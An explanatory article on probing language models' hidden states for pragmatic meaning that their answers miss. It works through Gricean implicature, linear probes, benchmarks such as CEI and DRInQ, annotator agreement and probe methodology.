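# Probing language models for pragmatic meaning that their answers miss

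## What are pragmatic features, and what does a probe measure?

Pragmatics is the study of what speakers mean by their words in a particular context, beyond what dictionary definitions and grammar convey. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, sometimes give wrong answers about such meaning. The model may never have computed the right meaning, or it may have computed information about the right meaning but still produced a different answer. To tell which happened, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the model and compare the probes' predictions with the model's answers.

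An exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates pragmatic meaning. Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and she replies, "I have to work." In an ordinary setting, Barb means that she is not going, although her sentence does not mention the party. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have meant only that she was going to work.

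### What is said and what is meant

The standard account of such cases comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he used the word "say" narrowly, to mean something close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, together with the people and time it refers to. In this sense, Barb says only that she has to work. She conveys that she is not going without saying it, and the listener infers it from the context. Meaning conveyed this way is called an implicature.

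The inference depends on the assumption that speakers cooperate. Under Grice's Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point. He divided this into more specific maxims: give enough information and not too much (quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Alan can then reason that a remark about work has no bearing on a question about a party unless Barb thinks that work will keep her away. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. She knows that Alan can see the connection, and she does nothing to block it, so he can conclude that she means she is not going. For this, Alan needs the words, the preceding question, some background knowledge (going to Paul's party is not part of Barb's job) and the belief that Barb shares all of it. Hearers rarely go through these steps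 consciously, and Grice required only that an argument of this kind be available.

A speaker can cancel an implicature. If Barb adds, "But I might be able to leave early," Alan can no longer conclude that she will stay away, though "I have to work" still means the same thing. Experimenters can therefore build pairs of items that share a sentence but differ in what the speaker conveys by it. Implicatures can also be indefinite, because several explanations may fit the same remark. In one of Grice's examples, a man says that a friend who works in a bank hasn't been to prison yet. He might be implying that the friend gives in to temptation, or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. This indefiniteness is one reason why people who label test items disagree.

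Barb's implicature depends heavily on Alan's question. Other wordings carry an implicature in most contexts, and Grice called these implicatures generalized. For example, "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even generalized implicatures vary with context. In reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the same sentence can convey that the speaker does not know. The difference between the two kinds matters for testing language models, because a model could often interpret "some" correctly from a learned association between two words, but it must use Alan's question to interpret Barb's reply.

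### Sarcasm, indirect requests and politeness

In probing, a pragmatic feature is any property of what a speaker means or does with an utterance that its literal content does not determine. Implicature is one of several examples.

Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. They both know she dreads his parties, and she answers, "Oh, I wouldn't miss it for the world." Her answer is sarcastic. Sarcasm, in the everyday sense, is irony with a target, and Grice analysed irony as an open breach of the maxim of quality. The speaker puts forward something that both parties know she does not believe. Unless the remark is pointless, she must be conveying a related claim, most obviously the opposite. A researcher can label Barb's remark for whether it is sarcastic and for whether she is going. A model could register the sarcastic tone and still get her plans wrong, so results for one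 label do not carry over to the other.

In an indirect request, the speaker makes a request by performing another kind of speech act. Searle's (1979) example in *Indirect speech acts* is "I want you to do it", which is a statement in form but primarily a request in use. A question can also be an indirect request. If Alan has no car and asks Barb, "Are you driving to Paul's party?", he may be asking for a lift. Grice defined implicature for cases in which someone says that something is the case, so the term doesn't strictly cover Alan's question, but being a request is still a pragmatic feature of the question.

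Barb's choice of words may also depend on who Alan is. Brown and Levinson (1987) proposed a general model of polite speech in *Politeness*, based on detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. The model centers on face, the public self-image that people want to protect. Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that positive face is the wish for others' approval and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Refusals, requests and criticisms threaten someone's face. On Brown and Levinson's account, speakers take more care over such acts, often by being less direct, when the hearer has more power over them, the social distance is greater, or the act imposes more.

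Suppose Alan is Barb's manager and wants her at the party. "I have to work" lets her refuse without saying no. She might just tell a close friend, "No, I can't stand his parties." Both replies convey that she is staying away, but they give different evidence about her relation to the listener. Researchers can therefore test whether a model encodes power or deference as well as intent. They need to define the labels for such a test carefully. Dimitrova-Galaczi found no agreed definition of politeness in the literature, and some scholars hold that politeness in non-Western cultures depends more on following the social norms for a setting than on the strategic choices that Brown and Levinson describe.

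### How a transformer gets from words to an answer

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words). For example, a common tokenizer divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

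These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the initial vector for "bat" may reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, but the animal features may fade in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text. In the same way, the vector for "work" in Barb's reply can take in information from Alan's question.

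A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. (Keller and Eisenmann reserve the term for older, recurrent networks, which carried a single running summary through the text, but work on probing applies it to transformers.) A model with 32 layers produces 640 hidden states for a 20-token exchange, one for each token after each layer, and a researcher has to choose which of them to examine. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so the hidden states for Alan's question cannot contain anything about Barb's reply. Researchers therefore often use the last token of the item, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it.

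A tester might add the question "Does Barb mean that she is not going?" to the exchange and ask for "yes" or "no". After the last layer, a final linear step gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. If "yes" receives the highest probability, the model will usually answer "yes". The readout is the computation that leads from a given hidden state to the answer. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, so they repeat the next-token computation many times between the exchange and the answer.

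### The linear probe

A probe gets at the hidden state without going through the readout. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, for instance the one at the last token of the exchange at layer 20. The label y records the pragmatic feature, with y = 1 if Barb means that she is not going and y = 0 if she does not. People supply this label, which is not part of the model's input. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the shifted total z = w·h + b into a probability, with z = 0 giving 0.5. A training procedure chooses w and b from many labelled exchanges and leaves the language model unchanged.

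Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, w = (2, 1), b = −1, and h = (1.5, −0.5) for Barb's original reply. Then w·h = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, which the probe converts to a probability of about 0.82 that Barb means she is not going. For the version in which she adds that she might be able to leave early, h = (0.25, −0.5), so w·h = 0, the total is −1, and the probability falls to about 0.27.

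The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along it, the more confidently the probe predicts that Barb is staying away. Later experiments can also test whether changing hidden states along w changes what the model does.

The model's own choice between "yes" and "no" has nearly the same form. Apart from a rescaling that most models apply first, the final step compares the last hidden state with one vector for "yes" and another for "no". If only these two answers are possible, then

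p(yes) = sigmoid((u_yes − u_no)·h)

where u_yes and u_no are those two vectors. Suppose that the probe and the readout use the same hidden state and that u_yes − u_no = (0, 1). Both versions of Barb's reply then give sigmoid(−0.5), a probability of about 0.38 for "yes", and the model answers "no" both times. That is correct for the version with the added sentence and wrong for the original. The two versions differ only in the first entry of h, which has no weight in the readout and a large weight in the probe. Nothing in the architecture, then, rules out a hidden state that separates the two readings and an answer that does not. Whether trained models behave like this is an empirical matter.

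### Decodable features and correct answers

A pragmatic feature is decodable when a probe predicts it on unseen items better than suitable baselines do. One baseline is a classifier that receives only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success may come only from words that correlate with the feature. A feature may or may not be decodable, and the model's answers may or may not be correct, which gives four cases.

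| | The model answers correctly | The model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature decodable** | The hidden states carry Barb's meaning, and the answer fits it. | The hidden states carry Barb's meaning, and the answer misses it. |
| **Feature not decodable** | The answer may be a lucky guess, or the model may encode her meaning in a form that the probe cannot find. | The model may lack the reading altogether, or the probe may have examined the wrong layer, token or form of encoding. |

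Research on missed pragmatic meaning concerns cases where a probe can decode the feature from the model's hidden state but the model's answer is wrong. This would suggest that at least part of the failure occurs between the hidden state and the answer. If the probe cannot decode the feature, the failure may occur earlier, when the model processes the exchange. But a failed linear probe cannot establish this, because it detects only information that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can pick out.

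If a model answers correctly and a probe succeeds on the same item, that does not show that the model used the information the probe detected. The model could have reached "yes" in another way, or because of an output bias (a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item).

The two halves of the table also rest on different kinds of evidence, because an answer can be judged from a single exchange while decodability has to be measured over many. A probe that guessed at random between two equally common labels would be right on about half of the items that the model answers wrongly (the error subset), so one exchange in which the probe is right and the model is wrong is weak evidence that the feature is decodable. The relevant evidence is the probe's performance across the whole error subset.

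Correctness depends on the prompt as well as the model. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave language models 520 questions about irony, indirect speech, metaphor, polite deceit and breaches of Grice's maxims. When the prompt included a short summary of Grice's theory and asked the model to reason along its lines, accuracy rose by as much as 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. In larger models, just naming a pragmatic theory raised accuracy by roughly one to three points. These results come from answers alone and from models of the GPT-4o generation. The models may have held information that their first answers didn't reveal, or the summary may have led them to work out a reading they had not computed before. The results fit both explanations equally well, and only examining the hidden states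 under the ordinary prompt could distinguish them.

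## When is a model's answer to a pragmatic question wrong?

A model's answer counts as wrong only if it differs from a label that someone chose. The label for Barb's "I have to work" is easy to choose, but pragmatic tests contain many remarks that careful readers interpret differently. The same model can also pass or fail an item depending on whether the tester reads its written answer or compares the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The label and the scoring method therefore determine which items end up in the error subset. The four studies below test pragmatic interpretation by examining models' outputs, not their hidden states.

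### Guessing the speaker's emotion

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Contextual Emotional Inference benchmark, a set of 300 short scenarios. Each scenario has a few sentences of context, the roles and relative power of a speaker and listener, and one remark. The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. In one scenario, a programmer has accidentally undone most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs and says, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness.

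The scenarios cover five kinds of indirect speech, with 60 for each. Fifteen undergraduates at Kenyon College labelled them as coursework. Three students were assigned to each kind, and each labelled all 60 scenarios in about an hour. If at least two students chose the same emotion, it became the correct answer. If all three differed, an adjudicator decided.

Llama-3.1-70B did best of the seven models tested, with 25.0% correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 13.0%. The average was 20.0%, and it barely changed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (20.2%) or included three worked examples (18.9%). The table gives the results for the plain prompt and a measure of how much the annotators agreed.

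| Kind of remark | Mean accuracy of the seven models | Best model | Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | 15.2% | 18.3% | 0.25 |
| Passive aggression | 16.0% | 20.0% | 0.22 |
| Strategic politeness | 25.5% | 33.3% | 0.20 |
| Mixed signals | 22.1% | 33.3% | 0.16 |
| Deflection | 21.2% | 26.7% | 0.06 |

Annotators agreed most about sarcasm, yet the models did worst on it. Chun and colleagues infer that the models' errors reflect processing failures and do not simply mirror human uncertainty. But the question was about emotion, so a model that answered "anger" for the teammate's remark could have recognised the sarcasm and still been marked wrong. Across the whole test, models answered "sarcasm" ten times. Since that was not one of the eight options, the researchers converted it to "disgust", which is the correct answer for only 4% of scenarios. The 15.2%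 therefore measures how often models and annotators chose the same emotion for a sarcastic remark. Models could have noticed the sarcasm much more often.

### How reliable are the CEI labels?

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators after allowing for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of annotator pairs that agree. P_e is the share that would agree if everyone chose labels at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

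In CEI, all three annotators agreed on 43 scenarios, exactly two agreed on 163, and all three gave different answers on 94. Each unanimous scenario has three agreeing pairs of annotators and each two-to-one scenario has one, so 292 of the 900 pairs agree, and the observed agreement (P_o) is about 0.32. The reported kappa of 0.21 implies chance agreement of about 0.145. For deflection, the confidence interval for kappa includes zero.

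Chun and colleagues compare the best model's 25% with "54% human majority agreement". That 54% is the share of scenarios (163 of 300) on which exactly two annotators agreed. It would have been zero if the annotators had been unanimous on every scenario, so it isn't an accuracy. On average, the annotators matched the final label 61% of the time, which is closer to an accuracy but too high, because each annotator's own choice helped to set that label. The 32% chance that two annotators agree doesn't have this problem. By that measure, the best model may be much closer to human performance than the published gap of 29 points, though the comparison is still rough because the model's answers are scored against the final labels, not against one person's choices. The researchers released the individual labels, so others can calculate how often a model matches a single annotator.

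The models also look weaker when compared with a program that always answers "surprise". Surprise is the correct answer for 23% of scenarios, so this program would beat six of the seven models under the plain prompt and come within about two points of the best. The paper compares the models with random guessing among eight emotions, which gives 12.5%.

The labels are least reliable where all three annotators differed. In one scenario, someone's sibling keeps going out and leaving them to cook, and they say, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, and the adjudicator settled on sadness. A model that answers "surprise" is marked wrong, but it agrees with as many annotators as a model that answers "sadness". The account of the adjudication is also inconsistent, because the adjudicator is reported to have reviewed 47 scenarios,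 half the number of three-way splits.

Chun and colleagues argue that low agreement should be expected because indirect remarks support several valid readings. They may be right about many of the scenarios, but if so, those scenarios shouldn't be scored against a single correct answer. Some of the disagreement could also come from the procedure. The annotators had no practice round with feedback, and an introductory overview referred to the listener's emotion while the detailed guidelines referred to the speaker's. A coarser label might be more reliable, because in 38 of the 94 three-way splits the annotators agreed on whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral.

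Finally, some answers were counted as wrong only because of their formatting. The plain prompt required a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers marked a reply wrong if their software could not extract an emotion from it. This happened with 37.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies and 27.7% of GPT-5-mini's, but never with Llama-3.1-70B's. Among the replies that the software could read, GPT-5-mini was right about 26% of the time, slightly more often than Llama. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, GPT-5-mini's formatting failures disappeared and its score rose from 18.7% to 24.3%.

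The researchers suggest probing as a next step to find out whether models encode pragmatic features that their answers miss. Anyone who tries this with CEI will first have to filter the wrong answers. Up to 94 of Llama-3.1-70B's 225 wrong answers could be on scenarios where the annotators gave three different answers. For GPT-5-mini, a probe might appear to reveal a hidden reading where the model had only produced badly formatted text.

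### Keeping only the items that people agree on

Another approach is to discard items on which people don't clearly agree. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this for questions that convey something other than a request for information. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model chooses among five possible meanings, such as "Please close the window" and "I would like to know whether you feel cold." The wrong options would be reasonable interpretations of the question in other contexts.

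GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the contexts and the intended meanings. Arai and Ren then showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five annotators chose the same option. That option became the correct answer, even where it differed from the intended meaning. The human consensus matched GPT-4o's intended meaning on 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the rest. The gap is partly due to selection, since disagreement with the intended meaning was one of the criteria for choosing the hard items. Even so, a test that used GPT-4o's intended meanings as the correct answers would have marked the usual human answer wrong on most of the hard items.

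On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 was the best of twelve models with 67% correct, and the human average was 88%. (The paper's introduction instead names GPT-4o as the best model, with 76%.) The way the items were selected favours people in this comparison. At least 80% of annotators matched the label on every item that passed the filter, and low agreement between models and people was one reason for calling an item hard.

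The errors are still informative, because many of them read more into a remark than the speaker meant. For example, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this to mean "I will help you, don't worry." A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself," a non-literal reading that adds an insult the context does not support. Labeling readings only as literal or non-literal would not capture this kind of mistake.

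### Choosing the right implicature without seeing the utterance

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) gave models an utterance and a possible interpretation and asked whether the interpretation was true or false. Their 271 items include 46 scalar implicatures, in which a speaker uses "some" and conveys "not all". Another 144 are short invented exchanges like Alan and Barb's, 50 come from recorded telephone conversations, and 31 come from newspaper articles.

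Two linguists judged whether the implicature was plausible in a shared batch of items, and they agreed on 85% of them. Kappa was only 0.34 because they judged nearly all the items plausible, which made chance agreement high. Kappa can therefore mislead when read alone. CEI's kappa of 0.21 isn't much lower, although its raw agreement was only 32%.

As a control, the researchers removed the utterance and its context and asked the models whether the bare interpretation was true. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the interpretation with and without the utterance.

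| Model | Scalar: with / without | Invented exchanges: with / without | Telephone conversations: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 83% / 96% | 81% / 44% | 44% / 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% / 100% | 77% / 88% | 60% / 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 94% / 96% | 77% / 76% | 42% / 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% / 100% | 27% / 98% | 10% / 82% |

Nine of the 28 model configurations accepted every scalar interpretation without being given the speaker's words. An interpretation such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is likely to be true regardless of what the speaker said, so a model can accept it from general knowledge. Of the four models in the table, only GPT-5.4 did clearly better on conversational implicatures with the conversation than without it. The control question was worded differently, which may explain some of the differences.

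Another weakness of the design is that the correct answer to every recognition item is "true", so a model scores 100% if it always answers "true" and zero if it always answers "false". Qwen 3 0.6B scored zero on all four types of implicature, an extreme case of output bias. Bias may also explain why Gemma 3's score on the telephone conversations fell from 70% with 4 billion parameters to 46% with 27 billion, though the study did not test this.

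The human scores don't have this problem because the researchers corrected for each participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings, which they did not do for the models' answers. Participants rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared each rating with that participant's own average. An item counted as recognised if its mean adjusted rating was above zero. People recognised 100% of the scalar implicatures, 91% of the items from invented exchanges and 78% of those from telephone conversations.

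The study's second test comes closer to correcting for bias. The researchers added a sentence that cancelled the implicature and checked whether the model's probability for the interpretation fell. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 23% of the implicatures in the invented exchanges, but its probability fell after the cancellation in 94% of them. When the researchers instead added a sentence that supported the implicature, the probability rose in 54% of cases, so it fell in at most 46%. So a general tendency to lose confidence after any extra sentence cannot explain the whole result. The model's probabilities changed with evidence about the speaker's meaning even where it answered "false", although part of the change may have come from words such as "though" and "unfortunately", which often introduce a cancellation.

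The newest model in the four studies is a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. CEI and DRInQ tested models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may be able to do better than any of these scores indicate.

### Answers, probabilities and explanations

An invented example with Alan and Barb shows how the two ways of scoring can give different results. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.45 for the interpretation that Barb is not going to the party, and the probability drops to 0.10 after she adds that she might be able to leave early. If the tester takes the more probable option each time, the model answers "false" twice and appears to have missed the implicature. The probabilities show that it distinguished the two versions but fell just short of answering "true" for the first.

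A third way to measure the model's judgement is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. With enough samples, the counts approach the probabilities, but Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected only ten answers per question from the GPT models, while they read exact option probabilities from the open models. A drop from 0.45 to 0.43 counts as a success for an open model but would often be invisible in ten samples. If a GPT model has already answered "false" ten times out of ten, its count cannot fall any further. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 without reasoning registered only 38% of cancellations in the telephone conversations, compared with 78% for Qwen 3 32B without reasoning. We can't tell from the study how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the measure.

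Hu and Levy (2023) stated their position in the title of their paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, draws on their work to explain how the two methods differ. A prompted answer depends on the model's ability to follow instructions and judge language, as well as on its expectations about the text. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding words, measures those expectations more directly. The true-or-false measure in the implicature study shares features with both methods, because the researchers used the model's probabilities but the model still had to process a question about an interpretation.

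Kang tested prompting and surprisal on the same 36 items, each with two possible interpretations, and found the prompted answers far more accurate. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on 86% of items and Gemini-flash-1.5 on 81%, compared with 92% for 20 human participants. When Kang counted the interpretation with the lower surprisal as the model's choice, GPT-Neo scored 44% and RoBERTa 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kang concludes that surprisal fails to capture human-like pragmatic behaviour. But Kang used the two methods on different models, and GPT-Neo and RoBERTa are much older. Separating the effect of the method from that of the model would require applying both methods to the same model.

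Forced choices can also hide a reasonable interpretation. One of Kang's items is "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", and the correct answer is that she could have painted it but didn't. Kang acknowledges that a reader might conclude only that she may or may not have painted it, but neither option expresses that.

A model could state this in a free explanation, which could also show that it recognised sarcasm before choosing the "wrong" emotion. None of the four studies scored explanations. In DRInQ, Arai and Ren asked models to justify their choices but graded only the option they selected. Asking for a justification made little difference to most models' accuracy, although GPT-5-mini rose from 56% to 62% on the hard items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 62%. More specific guidance had a larger effect on small models. On the full set, GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 41% to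 as much as 73% when the prompt explained how to approach the question, for instance by considering the literal meaning first and then the context. Larger models hardly changed. As with the Gricean prompts that Sato and colleagues tested, a more helpful prompt corrected many of the errors the small model made under the plain one.

Explanations take a lot of work to score, because people have to read them and may disagree about what they show. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues considered having models continue a conversation and checking whether the continuation fitted the implicature, but decided against it because of the annotation it would require. An explanation that precedes the answer also makes the answer harder to compare with a probe's output. The answer depends on all the text the model generated before it, whereas a probe trained at the end of the prompt uses only what the model computed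 before explaining. Option probabilities avoid this mismatch, because a researcher can train the probe at the position where the model computes them.

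## How is a probe tested on the items that the model gets wrong?

To test a probe on a model's errors, a researcher needs the correct label for each item, the model's answer, and the prediction of a probe that was not trained on that item. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on the items the model got wrong. The count depends on choices at every step, and a classifier that has learned nothing about the feature can still get a high score.

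### Writing the items and recording the answers

The items should differ in the pragmatic feature, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, and in little else. For example, the researcher could put Barb's "I wouldn't miss it for the world" after a sentence saying she dreads Paul's parties, and then after one saying she loves them. The remark is the same both times, so the hidden states at its last token can differ only because of the earlier sentence.

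*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses this design to study speaker intent. In each item, the sender shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. In one pair, both messages end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Before that, one sender says they are proud of it, and the other asks the reader to be blunt. Kwon built 60 such pairs from eight wordings of each intent, to test the probe on wordings it was not trained on.

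The model then answers every item under the same prompt. The simplest method is a forced choice, which compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers. If the model answers in free text instead, it can also fail by giving neither answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, a logic task without pragmatics. Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% in a forced choice but 84.8% in free text, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". These replies, like the badly formatted ones in CEI, don't belong in the error subset.

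A single answer also doesn't show how strongly the model favours it. For factual questions, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) recorded the answer produced by always picking the most probable token, plus five answers sampled from the model's probabilities. This separated errors where at least one sample was correct from errors where the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four samples. If a model's most probable answer to Barb's sarcastic remark is "sincere" but two of five samples are "sarcastic", a successful probe on that item is less surprising, because the model already gives the right answer some of the time.

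### Which label, token and layer?

Researchers can train probes on the same hidden states with different labels. For sums, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used the model's own output as the label in one experiment and the true answer in another. The label can also be whether the model's answer is correct. When there are only two possible answers, a probe trained this way indirectly reveals the right one. If the model answers "sincere" and the probe predicts an error, the remark should be sarcastic. But the probe may only have learned which items are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) attributes a large part of its correctness probes' success to difficulty that human annotators could also see. For pragmatic errors, the label should therefore be the feature itself, such as whether the remark is sarcastic.

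The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used AUROC to compare probes that predicted, from different token positions, whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply, and 0.85 at the token that gave the answer itself, such as "Hartford". The answer token was the best position for detecting errors, but by then the model had already produced its answer. Testing whether the model had Barb's meaning available before it answered requires a probe at or before the position where the model computes the answer.

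Choosing where to place the probe is harder when the model reasons in text first. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the model mentions a candidate answer may detect the upcoming mention, and that candidate may not be the model's final answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to avoid such problems by keeping only replies that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens, but its filter failed to remove 15 replies that gave the answer in bold type.

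Researchers can average the hidden states of all tokens instead of using just one. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions from Twitter and Reddit. Averaging did about as well as using the last token in early layers, but the last token generally did better in deeper layers, where its hidden state held more information from the context.

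Accuracy differs even more between layers. In Kwon's test on Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the sender's intent in 74% of messages at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the result, because one layer is likely to do well by luck. When Kwon shuffled the labels, accuracy still reached 61% at one of the three layers. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer with part of the training data and then testing only that layer. Villuri and colleagues repeated the choice for each of 30 train-test splits and got layer 18 every time for their smallest model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, discarded one of their older plots because they had picked its layer by test accuracy.

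### Training the probe

The probe described earlier, sigmoid(w·h + b), is a logistic regression. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label and p is the probe's probability that y = 1. A confident wrong prediction costs the most. Since w has thousands of weights and a study may have only a few hundred items, the probe can often fit its training items perfectly without learning anything general. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), a probe for Mistral on school mathematics problems had an AUROC of 1.00 in training and 0.57 on new problems. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights or by compressing the hidden states first. Kwon kept at most 40 numbers per hidden state and Yao and colleagues kept 64.

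The split between training and test items also matters, because a probe can succeed by recognising wording that appears in both. Kwon therefore trained the probe on seven wordings of each intent and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. Villuri and colleagues did the same with 30 types of logical argument.

A simpler probe takes the difference between the class means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

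Here μ₊ is the average hidden state of the sarcastic items and μ₋ that of the sincere ones. The score for a new item is w·h. The method has no weights to fit, but it ignores how the entries of h vary together. Suppose the first entry of h is s + n and the second is n, where s is 1 for sarcasm and 0 for sincerity, and n is noise that averages zero in both classes. The difference of means is (1, 0), so the score is s + n, with all the noise. Logistic regression can learn weights close to (1, −1), which cancel the noise and leave s.

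On Yao and colleagues' Twitter questions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means. On the Reddit questions it was only slightly better. Even where their scores were close, the two probes ranked largely different questions as most rhetorical. Of the questions that at least one probe ranked in its top fifth, only about a quarter were in the top fifth for both. Two probes with similar overall scores could therefore correctly classify different items among those that the model gets wrong.

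### Finding a direction without labels

Both of these probes learn from human labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find what the model treats as true without them. The researcher turns each question into two texts, such as "Is Barb being sarcastic? Yes" and "Is Barb being sarcastic? No", and takes a hidden state from each. Standardising the "Yes" and "No" texts separately removes most of the difference that comes from the added word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises

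[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The other term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both were 0.5, the loss would be 0.25.

The weakness is that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can satisfy these conditions perfectly, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the item mentions a party, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The loss would be zero, although the probe would have nothing to do with sarcasm.

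This happened in practice when Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word, and the method's accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's. This is a serious problem for pragmatics, because the test items are full of people's opinions and of literal meanings that compete with the intended one. Researchers also need some labels to decide which end of the direction means "true".

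In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) added checks to the method. They tested whether the probe's scores reverse when a statement about a social group is negated and, as a control, replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The control can expose a probe that merely responds to an extra word, but it doesn't identify the property that the probe has found. A labelled probe is therefore better when people can agree on the labels.

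Two other tools also use no labels for the feature. The logit lens applies the model's final step to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows how the scores for "sarcastic" and "sincere" change from layer to layer. It misses any information that the final step ignores. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. Some of these features may correspond to sarcasm, but researchers have to find them and check what they represent.

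### A lower bound on the decoded errors

If a study reports only overall accuracies, simple arithmetic can still show how many errors the probe must have decoded. Let p be the probe's accuracy and m the model's, with both scored on the same items against the same labels. Let a be the share of items that both get right, b the share that only the probe gets right, and c the share that only the model gets right. Then

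p = a + b and m = a + c, so b = p − m + c

Since c cannot be negative, b is at least p − m. The model's errors make up 1 − m of all items, so the share of them that the probe decodes is

b/(1 − m) ≥ (p − m)/(1 − m)

Suppose that the probe's accuracy is p = 0.90 and the model's is m = 0.65 on 1,000 items. The probe is right on 900 items and the model on 650. At most 650 of the probe's correct predictions can be on items that the model also gets right, so at least 250 must be on the 350 items that the model gets wrong. The probe's accuracy on those 350 items is therefore between about 71% and 100%.

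Villuri and colleagues tested their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 1,200 logic items, half of which were valid conclusions. The model answered "YES" to all of them, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states was right on 89.8% of the same items. Items the model got right can account for at most 50 percentage points of that, so the probe must have been right on at least 0.398/0.5, or about 80%, of the items the model got wrong.

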